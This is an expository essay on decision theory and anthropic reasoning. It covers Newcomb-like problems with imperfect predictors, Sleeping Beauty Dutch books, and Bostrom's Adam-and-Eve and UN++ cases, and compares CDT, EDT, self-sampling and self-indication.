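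Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They agree that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and at the exit, but find no inconsistency. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* attributes the paradox to how the problem is formulated, and argues that a proper formulation never groups two decisions on the same route into one situation.

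Piccione and Rubinstein are less sure. Their own resolution treats the driver as a separate self at each exit and has each self take the other's behaviour as given. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend this approach to games with several players and show that every finite game has at least one solution of this kind. But Piccione and Rubinstein also see some appeal in the opposite assumption, that whatever rule the driver adopts now he would adopt at the other exit too, and they think neither assumption is right in every case. The same choice of assumption separates the first view of the two-run case, on which the agent affects only the run it is in, from the second and third, on which one decision settles both runs.

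### A predictor that is right three times in four

The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is imperfect. Cooper and colleagues suggest one way a predictor could be right 75% of the time. It tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, it fills the opaque box with probability one half. If tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box.

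This has the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, with one run after heads and two after tails. A halfer assigns probability 1/4 to being the simulation, and a thirder assigns 1/3. With the usual prizes the difference doesn't affect the choice, because both numbers far exceed 1/1001, the probability above which CDT favours taking one box.

It does matter when the visible sum is larger. Suppose the transparent box holds $400,000 and the agent, simulated or real, wants the real run to get as much money as possible. Judged in advance, the two plans are worth:

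One box: 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000

Both boxes: 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $400,000 = $650,000

The best plan is to take one box. In the simulation, doing so gains $1,000,000 for the real run, and in the real run it costs $400,000. CDT therefore values taking one box above taking both by:

Thirding: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 = $66,667

Halfing: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000

CDT with thirding agrees with the best plan, but CDT with halfing takes both boxes. As with the driver, the thirding figure is the best plan's advantage, $100,000, divided by the expected number of runs, 1.5. Halfing gives the simulation too little weight because it splits the probability of tails between the simulation and a real run.

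EDT needs the other belief rule, halfing. An EDT agent that uses halfing gives tails a probability of 1/2 and arrives at $750,000 and $650,000, the same values as the planner. If it uses thirding, it gives tails a probability of 2/3 and overestimates how responsive the predictor is to its choice. The table gives the largest visible sum that each agent would leave behind.

| | Takes one box if the visible sum is below |
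|---|---|
| Best plan | $500,000 |
| CDT with thirding | $500,000 |
| CDT with halfing | $333,333 |
| EDT with halfing | $500,000 |
| EDT with thirding | $666,667 |

A halfer who follows CDT also has to know how the predictor makes its errors. Suppose it always simulates the agent, and then does the opposite of what the simulation indicates one time in four. It is still right 75% of the time, but now there are always two runs, so both rules give a probability of 1/2 to being the simulation. Taking one box there raises the chance of a full box from 25% to 75%, which is worth $500,000. CDT's sum becomes

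1/2 × $500,000 − 1/2 × $400,000 = $50,000

Now the halfer takes one box. The two predictors fill the box equally often in response to each plan, so an agent interested only in money has no obvious reason to treat them differently. The thirder takes one box against both. Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that, with thirding, the plans CDT permits do not depend on which simulation model the agent uses, provided the model fits how the predictor responds.

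### Dependence that is not exact copying

Many Newcomb-like problems contain no simulation. Cooper and colleagues ask whether an agent could treat these problems as if they did contain one, so that CDT would still permit the best plan. They use a dependence function to describe anything that responds to the agent's plan. For every probability with which the agent might act, the function gives the probability of each possible response.

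Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins named Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, and a drug makes her forget the first choice before she makes the second. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoffs are as follows.

| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

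If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is just how Theodora would behave if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Over two occasions, there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Generalised thirding, which extends thirding to any such problem, makes the probability of being in a given situation proportional to the expected number of times it occurs. Dorothea therefore gives probability 1/7 to being the real one and 6/7 to being one of the simulations.

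If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations split, and it helps only if Theodora also cooperates on her other occasion. The expected gain from cooperating works out as

6/7 × 4 × F(p) × p(1 − p) − 1/7 × 2

CDT permits a plan if, given that she expects to follow it, no act looks better than those the plan might have her perform. Three plans meet this condition.

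| Probability of cooperating | Value judged in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

Cooperating 88% of the time is the best plan, but CDT also permits always defecting, and even the worst plan, cooperating 36% of the time. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer gave the general condition for exact copies. CDT with thirding permits a plan whenever its value does not slope upward in the direction of any act. The best plan meets this condition, but the worst plan can too, because the slope can be zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. The 36% plan is at least unstable. If Dorothea leaned slightly towards cooperating, cooperating would look better and she would move towards 88%, while if she leaned towards defecting, she would end up always defecting.

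When Cooper and colleagues say that CDT can agree with the best plan, they mean that the best plan is one of the plans CDT permits. Dorothea needs some other way to choose between them. She could compare their values from the outside and pick the plan with the highest, but then she would be using the ex ante standard directly, and it would be less clear what her belief about being a simulation had contributed.

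Simulations that sample a fixed number of acts can reproduce a dependence function exactly only if it is a polynomial of a certain kind. In a second version of the story, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random 20% of the time, and Theodora cooperates on each occasion with a probability equal to the square root of 0.8p + 0.1. No finite number of simulations can reproduce this function exactly. One can get closer by adding more simulations, or settle for a model that responds correctly to small changes in the plan Dorothea expects to follow.

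The last method, generalised generalised thirding, leaves out the simulations. Like thirding, it counts how often each person or thing can be expected to act, but it multiplies each count by a weight linked to how quickly its behaviour changes when the agent's plan shifts a little. It also specifies how the agent's act would alter the other's behaviour if the agent were in the other's place. In the second version of the story, one suitable set of weights gives Dorothea a 1/6 probability of being herself. Always cooperating then beats defecting by 1/6 for her, and it is also the best plan. The method works whenever the dependence function has a slope everywhere.

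It fails when the function jumps. Suppose a predictor reads the agent's program, works out the probability that it will take one box, and puts $1 million in the opaque box if that probability is at least one half. With $1,000 in the transparent box, the best plan is to take one box half the time, which is worth $1,000,500 on average. CDT permits this mixture only if both acts look equally good, so the $1,000 that the agent would lose by taking one box as the real run must exactly balance whatever it might gain by doing so in the predictor's place. If the transparent box held $2,000 instead, the best plan would be the same, but the agent would need different beliefs about its location for the two acts to look equally good. Cooper and colleagues do not let those beliefs depend on the prizes.

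They prove the stronger result that, in at least one problem with a jump, no theory of belief that meets two modest conditions lets the agent reach the best plan. First, the theory must give some probability to the agent being an exact copy, if one may exist, and must treat the agent's act as making that copy more likely to act the same way. Second, it must give no probability to situations that cannot occur. Their positive results also require each run to randomise independently, and they show that this assumption is necessary too.

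### Which combinations lose money

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers often take vulnerability to a Dutch book as a sign of irrational beliefs, and several have tried to settle the Sleeping Beauty dispute with Dutch book arguments.

Piccione and Rubinstein made a similar argument in 1997, using a game with the same structure. At each run, the agent is offered a bet that wins $1.10 in the world with one run and loses $1 in the world with two. A halfer expects to gain five cents from each bet, so it accepts. But in the world with two runs it accepts twice and loses $2, so on average it loses 45 cents.

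In 2004, the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock showed how a bookmaker could turn this into a guaranteed loss. On Sunday, Beauty accepts an even bet that loses her $15 if the coin lands heads and wins her $15 if it lands tails. At each waking, the bookmaker offers her another bet, which wins her $10 on heads and loses her $10 on tails. To ensure that he knows no more than she does, he sleeps and wakes on her schedule and takes the same drug. If she accepts every bet, she loses $5 however the coin lands. On heads she loses $15 and wins $10, and on tails she wins $15 and loses $10 at each of two wakings.

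*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) follows R. A. Briggs's 2010 presentation of the bets. Briggs pointed out that only some halfers would accept them. A halfer who follows CDT considers one waking at a time and finds the second bet fair, so a few extra cents will persuade her to take it. A halfer who follows EDT expects to do the same thing at both wakings, sees that she would lose $20 on tails, and refuses. Briggs then devised a second Dutch book for thirders who follow EDT. The Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and the bet at each waking loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. Together the bets again lose $5 however the coin lands.

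| | Value of Hitchcock's waking bet | Value of Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with halfing | $0 | −$7.50 |
| CDT with thirding | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
| EDT with halfing | −$5 | −$5 |
| EDT with thirding | −$10 | $0 |

An agent accepts a bet worth $0 if the bookmaker adds a few cents. The two combinations that always refuse are the ones that matched the best plan against the 75% predictor. In both cases they do so because they count the extra tails waking exactly once, as an agent has to. A thirder counts it in her beliefs, and a follower of EDT counts it by expecting her act to be repeated. A thirder who follows EDT therefore counts it twice, and an agent who is neither a thirder nor a follower of EDT leaves it out.

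Briggs proved that CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing are both safe from Dutch books, assuming that the agent is sure to bet the same way at wakings she can't tell apart and that accepting a bet is not evidence about what she is betting on. Ahmed's bets on the remote past violate the second assumption, since Suzie can infer from her choice of bet whether P is true. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), which follows Oesterheld and Conitzer, also pairs CDT with thirding and EDT with a form of halfing. This form, double halving, keeps the probability of heads at one half even after Beauty learns that it is Monday, whereas an ordinary halfer raises it to 2/3.

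Thirders also face a supposed Dutch book, from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. It replaces Briggs's waking bet with one that loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails. If the bookmaker offers it only on Monday, Beauty loses $5 overall, whichever way the coin lands. But if she knows he will come only on Monday, she can tell from his arrival what day it is, and she will refuse. If he comes at every waking, she makes $5 overall after tails. The loss is certain only if he misleads her about when he will offer the bet.

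EDT with halfing is less secure than the table suggests. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, constructs a variant in which agents who follow EDT lose money whichever belief rule they use. The result depends on treating an act as evidence about what the agent would do in situations that look different from the current one but are symmetrical with it.

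Coloured rooms show how that can cause trouble. Suppose a second coin toss decides whether Beauty's Monday room is red or blue, and any Tuesday waking is in a room of the other colour. She wakes in a red room. This rules out only one of the four equally likely combinations, heads with a blue Monday room. Heads then has a probability of 1/3, even for a halfer who starts with the worlds and removes those that do not fit what she sees. If she also thinks accepting a bet in a red room shows that she would accept it in a blue one, she values Briggs's waking bet as a thirder following EDT would, and she loses $5.

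An evidentialist who insists that her choice in the red room is no evidence of what she would do in the blue one will find it hard to explain why the twins in blue and red hats, who were in much the same position, should decline the $1,000.

### Good decisions and justified beliefs

Because of these results, some people are tempted to choose a belief rule by its consequences. Conitzer examines this method in a later paper, *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017). The method is to build a decision problem around the disputed belief, work out what the agent would do under each candidate belief, and reject any belief that leads it to act badly. But bad results count against a belief and a decision rule together. If a halfer who follows CDT loses money, she can drop either halfing or CDT. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* drops CDT, arguing that it is unsuitable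 for Beauty because it allows that she might choose anything at her other waking.

In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz argues that a halfer's vulnerability to Dutch books doesn't show that she is irrational. Causalists should have some sympathy for this view, since they already hold that rational people can predictably leave Newcomb's problem with less money than everyone else.

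Perhaps we should judge beliefs by their accuracy instead of their profits. A common measure penalises a belief by the square of its distance from the truth. Let x be Beauty's probability for heads. After heads she incurs a penalty of (1 − x)² at her only waking, and after tails she incurs x² at each of two. If we add up the penalties, the expected total is

1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × 2x²

which is lowest when x is 1/3. If we average the penalties within each world, the 2 disappears and the best value is 1/2. So accuracy favours thirding if every waking counts, and halfing if every world counts equally. Briggs argues that followers of CDT should use the total and followers of EDT the average, which leads back to the same two combinations.

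For exact copies, thirding does have support that doesn't depend on its results. Elga's argument for it doesn't involve money, and over many repetitions thirding matches how often Beauty wakes after each outcome. An agent that really may be a simulation can hold the thirding belief for those reasons, and the agreement between CDT and the best plan is then a welcome consequence.

The beliefs in Dorothea's case are harder to accept. Cooper and colleagues look for beliefs that justify good plans, and they require that these beliefs not depend on the payoffs, so that the agent cannot invent whatever belief would produce the right answer. But the probabilities are not unique. If Dorothea imagines three simulations on each occasion, she gives probability 1/7 to being herself. She could just as well imagine a fourth that Theodora always ignores, and then the probability would fall to 1/9 while CDT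 permitted exactly the same plans. In the version with the square root, one set of weights makes the probability 1/6 and another makes it 1/3. If these were estimates of how likely she is to be Dorothea, at most one could be correct, and she would have no way of finding out which.

Under this method, she must also set aside what she can see. Cooper and colleagues observe that if twins wear shoes of different colours, CDT may be unable to recommend the best plan to an agent that considers only situations matching its own observations. They therefore let the agent give some probability to situations that do not match. A woman who sees that her shoes are brown would have to give some probability to being the twin in black shoes. It is easier to read her 1/7 as a weight that helps her choose a plan than as a degree of belief she ought to hold.

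## Can a choice about future people make a past event likely?

When a halfer learns that it is Monday, her confidence in heads rises only to 2/3, because tails adds only one waking. If tails added a billion wakings, she would be almost certain of heads. *The Doomsday argument, Adam & Eve, UN⁺⁺, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001) replaces the wakings with people and lets the agent choose how many there will be. In one case, one member of a couple shuffles a deck, and the couple then seem able to determine the top card by making a decision about their descendants.

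### Two assumptions about observers

Bostrom's cases rely on the self-sampling assumption, under which one reasons as if one were randomly selected from all actual observers, past, present and future. Under its main rival, the self-indication assumption, one also favours worlds with more observers. If two worlds are otherwise equally likely and one has ten times as many observers, that world becomes ten times as probable as the other.

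*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) counts each of Beauty's wakings in the Sleeping Beauty problem as an observer. It then matches self-sampling with the halfer view, that the probability of heads is 1/2 when she wakes, and self-indication with the thirder view, that it is 1/3. The match isn't exact, because Beauty exists however the coin lands, whereas self-indication is also used to compare worlds whose inhabitants might never have existed.

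The best-known use of self-sampling is the doomsday argument, developed by Brandon Carter and John Leslie. Olum (2000) illustrates it in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* by supposing that the total number of humans will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. About 60 billion have lived so far. A random human is a thousand times more likely to be, say, the 60-billionth person born if the total is the smaller one. Someone who initially thought the two totals equally likely should therefore become 99.9% confident that humanity will end early.

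### Adam, Eve and the top card

In Serpent's Advice, Adam and Eve are the first two people, and they know that if they have a child, God will expel them from Eden and they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy. If Eve has a child, the couple will have been the first two of billions of people, an extraordinarily unlikely position for a random person, whereas if she doesn't, they will be the only two people ever to live. Even if biology alone would make pregnancy 50% likely, self-sampling reduces the risk to less than one in a billion.

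In Lazy Adam, Adam is tired of hunting, and he and Eve have a sure way of producing a child. They firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The chance of such a deer appearing is normally one in 10,000. If a child would lead to a total population of two billion, self-sampling raises that chance to about 99.999%. Adam can repeat the method, but he would have to be ready to have something like 10⁴⁰ descendants to expect a deer on ten mornings.

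Eve's Card Trick concerns a past event. Adam shuffles a deck in the morning. Later Eve, who has not touched the cards, decides she wants the queen of spades to have been the top card. She and Adam resolve to have a child unless it was. Suppose again that the total population will be two billion people if they have a child and two people if they don't.

| | Queen on top | Another card on top |
|---|---|---|
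| Prior probability | 1/52 | 51/52 |
| People who ever live | 2 | 2,000,000,000 |
| Chance that a random person is one of the first two | 1 | 1/1,000,000,000 |

Self-sampling multiplies the first row by the third. Given that Eve is one of the first two people, the probability of the queen is

(1/52 × 1) / (1/52 × 1 + 51/52 × 1/1,000,000,000) ≈ 0.99999995

There is only about one chance in 20 million that another card is on top. Self-indication multiplies all three rows, so the probability of the queen is

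(1/52 × 2 × 1) / (1/52 × 2 × 1 + 51/52 × 2,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000) = 2/104 = 1/52

Under self-indication, someone who knew about the resolution but not her own place in history would think it extremely unlikely that the queen was on top, because nearly all possible people live in worlds where another card was. Learning that she is one of the first two people exactly cancels that reduction in probability.

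Bostrom reports in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* that Leslie rejects the serpent's argument. Leslie thinks self-sampling works smoothly only if the relevant part of the future is virtually settled, and a pregnancy may depend on chance. This objection doesn't help with the card trick, because the shuffle has already settled which card is on top and, if the couple's resolution is firm, whether they will have descendants.

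### A government that plans for gamma-ray bursts

Bostrom's UN++ case is closer than Adam and Eve to something people might one day be able to do, since nobody can now be one of the first two people. In 2100, an all-powerful and very stable world government learns that a series of gamma-ray bursts may damage human settlements. Each burst has a 90% chance of happening. The government resolves that for every burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by some factor m.

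Suppose m is 1,000. Self-sampling then reduces the probability of a burst to

(0.9 × 1/1,000) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000) ≈ 0.009

or less than 1%. For ten independent bursts, the chance that none happens rises from one in ten billion to about 91%. But the government must be prepared to multiply the human population by 10³⁰ if all ten happen, so a long series of successes soon requires an absurd commitment.

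Olum gives a similar example with a nearby star that has a 90% chance of becoming a supernova. He points out that the argument works equally well if the star has already exploded, or failed to, but its light has not yet reached Earth.

### Bostrom's defence

Bostrom accepts that, given self-sampling, Adam and Eve should expect the coincidence, but he denies that it would have happened if they had tried. Using a simplified version of Lewis's account of conditionals, he considers the possible world most like ours in which Adam makes his resolution. That world has the same laws and the same history up to that moment, so the deer are where they were and no wounded deer comes past. By the same reasoning, the deck is still in the order in which Adam shuffled it, and the top card is probably not the queen.

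Adam can't reason this way because he doesn't know, as we do, that many people lived after him. If he knew that we would exist, he could infer that any such resolution would fail, because a successful one would leave him without descendants. But for him we are only hypothetical people, so he can't adopt our better-informed opinion.

Bostrom also compares the resolution to a falling barometer. When Adam makes the resolution, he learns only what he has resolved to do, which is a sign that a deer will come but does not cause it to come.

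Applying the defence to UN++ leads Bostrom to two claims that seem odd together. The first is that we have strong reason to think the bursts will not happen if we carry out the plan. The second is that if we don't carry it out, it is false that doing so would have prevented them. Bostrom thinks both can be true because the probabilities depend on our place in history, while an objective account of what would have happened may leave this out. Olum finds the combination strange and thinks it simpler to reject the reasoning that leads to it.

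It is also disputed whether Adam should have expected a deer at all. Bostrom compares him to a prisoner in one of a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. Every prisoner should bet on blue, although ten will lose through bad luck. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* objects that Adam's confidence is unreasonable whether or not he turns out to be wrong. If a theory implied that people who felt lucky should be 90% sure of heads, their wrong guesses would be the theory's fault rather than bad luck.

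The astronomer Milan Ćirković replies that these situations will almost never arise. Suppose Eve would ordinarily think the couple 50% likely to make their resolution about the queen, and that they will stay childless if they don't make it. Self-sampling reduces this probability to 1 in 53, because making the resolution would probably lead to billions of people. *Alternatives* finds this just as strange, since what people expect themselves to do should not depend in this way on how many descendants they would have. Even if the situation is unlikely, we can still ask what someone in it should believe.

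### Does Eve have a reason to act?

Suppose finding the queen on top is worth $1,000 to Eve, and having to leave Eden with billions of descendants is as bad as losing $1 billion. If she accepts self-sampling, EDT values making the resolution at about

$1,000 − 0.000000051 × $1,000,000,000 = $949

If the couple will stay childless without the resolution, its absence gives Eve no evidence about the card. The probability of a queen is then 1/52, so not making the resolution is worth about $19. EDT recommends making it. The recommendation is the same if the resolution is called an indication rather than a cause, because EDT uses indications.

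CDT recommends against the resolution. The queen is already on top or it isn't, so the resolution cannot bring Eve the $1,000 and can only expose her to exile. If she is sure she won't make the resolution, CDT values making it at $981 million less than not making it. If she is sure she will, she is nearly certain of the queen, but making the resolution is still worth $51 less. Bostrom's distinction therefore removes the reason to act for a follower of CDT, but not for a follower of EDT who accepts self-sampling.

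But even a follower of CDT keeps the strange belief. If the couple have already made the resolution for some other reason, she should be willing to bet $1 million against $1 that the queen is on top, because the resolution helps her predict the card even though it can't influence it.

Bostrom reaches similar verdicts about UN++. He says that non-causal decision theories recommend the plan if a burst would be bad enough. Causal theories reject it, unless one thinks that a sufficiently long run of coincidences would count as causation. In that case, a government that expects to adopt the plan has reason to think it has power over the bursts, and so has reason to adopt the plan, while a government that expects to reject the plan has reason to reject it. The theory therefore supports whichever choice the government first expects to make, whereas in the Meta-Newcomb problem CDT recommends against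 whichever choice the agent first expects to make.

The card trick also differs from the two-run case in its evidence. If a million agents went through the two-run case, each would find that its replica had made the same choice. If a million couples in separate Edens made Eve's resolution, only about 19,000 would find the queen on top. An evidentialist can defend taking one box by pointing to what usually happens to people who do, but she cannot defend the card trick that way.

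If all million Edens were real, even self-sampling would no longer give Eve a reason to try the trick. She would be a random member of a population that included all the first couples, and only one in 52 of those couples would have the queen on top. Olum makes the same point about the doomsday argument, which works only if there is a single universe. Leslie accepts that, but Olum thinks it strange for the correct probabilities to differ so much from the odds that would win bets over many repetitions.

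### Narrowing the reference class

In a later chapter of his book, *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom offers a way to avoid expecting these coincidences. Self-sampling means reasoning as if one were a random member of a set of observers, called the reference class. He proposes sampling instead from "observer-moments", brief stages of observers' lives, and letting the reference class depend on what the observer knows at that moment.

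He explains the idea with a coin toss. Heads creates a man with a black beard and another with a white beard, while tails creates only the black-bearded man. Each spends an hour in the dark, unable to see his beard, and then an hour in the light. Suppose the black-bearded man, once the light is on, includes every stage of both lives in his reference class. After tails, one of the two stages is his present one, and after heads, one of the four. His probability for heads is therefore

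(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

If his reference class includes only stages in which someone knows that he has a black beard, his situation is equally likely under heads and tails, so his probability for heads stays at 1/2. Eve could likewise include only people who know that they are one of the first two. She was then certain to be in that position whichever card was on top, so her probability that it is the queen returns to 1/52.

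The reference class must not be too narrow, either. Bostrom considers restricting it to observer-moments indistinguishable from one's own. Suppose one theory of a vast universe implies that most observers measure the physical constants correctly and get our results, while another implies that only a few deluded observers get those results. Our measurements should favour the first theory. But both theories imply that some observers get our results, so if the class contains only those observers, the measurements favour neither theory. The class must therefore include some observers whose evidence differs from ours. Bostrom gives no complete rule for choosing them, and he allows that someone could still use the widest class and accept the consequences.

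*Alternatives* argues that a narrower class also conflicts with ordinary probabilistic reasoning. Suppose Eve knows about the resolution but not who she is, and gives the queen a probability of 1/52. If she learns that she is a later descendant, the probability falls to zero. If she learns that she is Eve, it stays at 1/52 under the narrower class. Learning who she is can therefore lower the probability but never raise it, so she should have given the queen less than 1/52 from the start.

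Bostrom answers that learning who one is involves more than gaining a fact. The black-bearded man in the light can no longer truthfully think "this is a moment at which I don't know the colour of my beard", so he need not simply update his earlier probabilities. Double halfers must say something similar about Beauty learning that it is Monday.

### Counting possible people

Self-indication gives 1/52 without any decision about whom to include. Olum supports it with a pair of experiments. In one, an experimenter tosses a fair coin and selects ten people at random from a large pool if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. She puts them in numbered rooms. Someone who learns that she selected him should be about 99% confident of tails, because tails made his selection a hundred times more likely. If he then learns that he is in one of the first ten rooms, his confidence in tails should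 return to 50%.

In the other experiment, she has promised to include him however the coin lands and assigns him a room at random. He should then start out 50% confident of heads and become 99% confident on learning that he is in one of the first ten rooms. Olum thinks self-sampling treats everyone as if they had received this promise. But she could have promised at most ten people a place however the coin lands, so if it lands tails, most of the thousand cannot reason this way.

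Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher case shows the drawback of self-indication. Physicists have narrowed their search to two theories that they consider equally plausible, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to test the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times likelier to be true. Suppose they run the experiment anyway, and it favours the theory with fewer observers, with only a one in a million chance of error. Under self-indication, the philosopher should still give odds of a million to one on the theory with more observers.

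Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion if the theories are equally likely before anyone counts observers. He compares the case to a single theory on which universes of both sizes exist, where anyone should expect to be in a large one. But he adds that a theory may deserve a lower prior probability in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes, just as a stranger's promise to repay a dollar becomes less credible as the promised sum grows. If so, the lower prior cancels the advantage the larger theory gains from having more observers. *Alternatives* replies that self-sampling is presumptuous too. It would lead a philosopher to reject good archaeological evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans because that evidence would make us unusually late in human history.

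Even under self-indication, some arrangements about future observers affect beliefs about the past. Self-indication cancels the effect in Eve's case because she knows that she is one of the first two people. But suppose that someone shuffles a deck on Sunday, and Beauty then arranges for researchers to wake her a thousand times if the queen is on top and once if it isn't, erasing her memory each time. If Beauty is a thirder, then whenever she wakes she should give the queen a probability of 1,000/1,051, or about 95%. Over many repetitions, about 95% of her wakings would follow a shuffle that put the queen on top. However, the queen would still be on top in only one experiment in 52, so the arrangement doesn't influence the shuffle.

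### Deciding without the probabilities

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory drops both assumptions. An agent gives each world the probability that an outsider would, then considers how its decision is linked to other agents' decisions. A linking restricts the combinations of decisions that the agents could reach, and it is self-confirming if it becomes true when they all believe it. For identical agents, "we shall decide alike" is self-confirming, but "we shall decide differently" is not. The agent adopts self-confirming linkings with others who would do the same, then makes the best choice given those linkings.

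What is best depends on how the agent values the others. Suppose that at every waking Beauty can pay £x for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails. If she adds up the gains of all her wakings, her expected gain is

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2

and she should buy at any price below 67p, as a thirder would. If she averages the gains within each world, it is

1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x

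and she should buy only below 50p, as a halfer would. On this theory, the presumptuous philosopher may accept very long odds if he cares about all his copies, because many more of them will win the same bet in the larger universe. If he is selfish, he bets at even odds.

Under the rule, the probability of the gamma-ray bursts also stays at 90%, so a government that cares about total welfare gains no protection from its plan. But if one burst would lower average welfare by ten units, and the government responds by making the total population a thousand times larger, with new lives at the ordinary level, the average harm falls to a hundredth of a unit. A government that cares only about the average may therefore adopt the plan without expecting fewer bursts, even though the plan does nothing for the people they hurt. This choice is still odd, but because of the government's values instead of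 its beliefs.

Armstrong's theory has problems too. Physicists want to know which theory is true, as well as how to bet on it, and Armstrong doesn't tell them how confident to be. He also finds that two reasonable definitions of selfishness give Beauty different prices for the coupon. When the linked agents are not identical, they need an agreed way to divide the gains, which he doesn't provide.

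### Why the card is not a replica

No earlier copy of Eve takes part in the shuffle, and the order of the cards does not depend on anything that goes through her reasoning. Quasi-causation would not connect her resolution to the queen, because a card is not a replica of a decision. FDT also gives her no reason to make the resolution, because the deck does not compute what she will choose. An outsider who understands the two-run case can infer that the box is full from seeing the agent take one box at noon, but Bostrom's outsider, who is not in Eve's reference class, learns nothing about the card from watching her resolve.

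Olum describes what it would take to create a real connection between your position and a chance event. One person tosses a coin and calls the result, and the experimenter knows in advance whether the call will be right. If it will be, she puts you in one of the first ten of a thousand rooms. If not, she puts you in any of the thousand at random. If you find yourself in one of the first ten, you should be about 99% confident that the call is right. But your room is evidence about the call because the experimenter used her foresight to choose it, and nobody looks at the top card to choose Eve's place in history.
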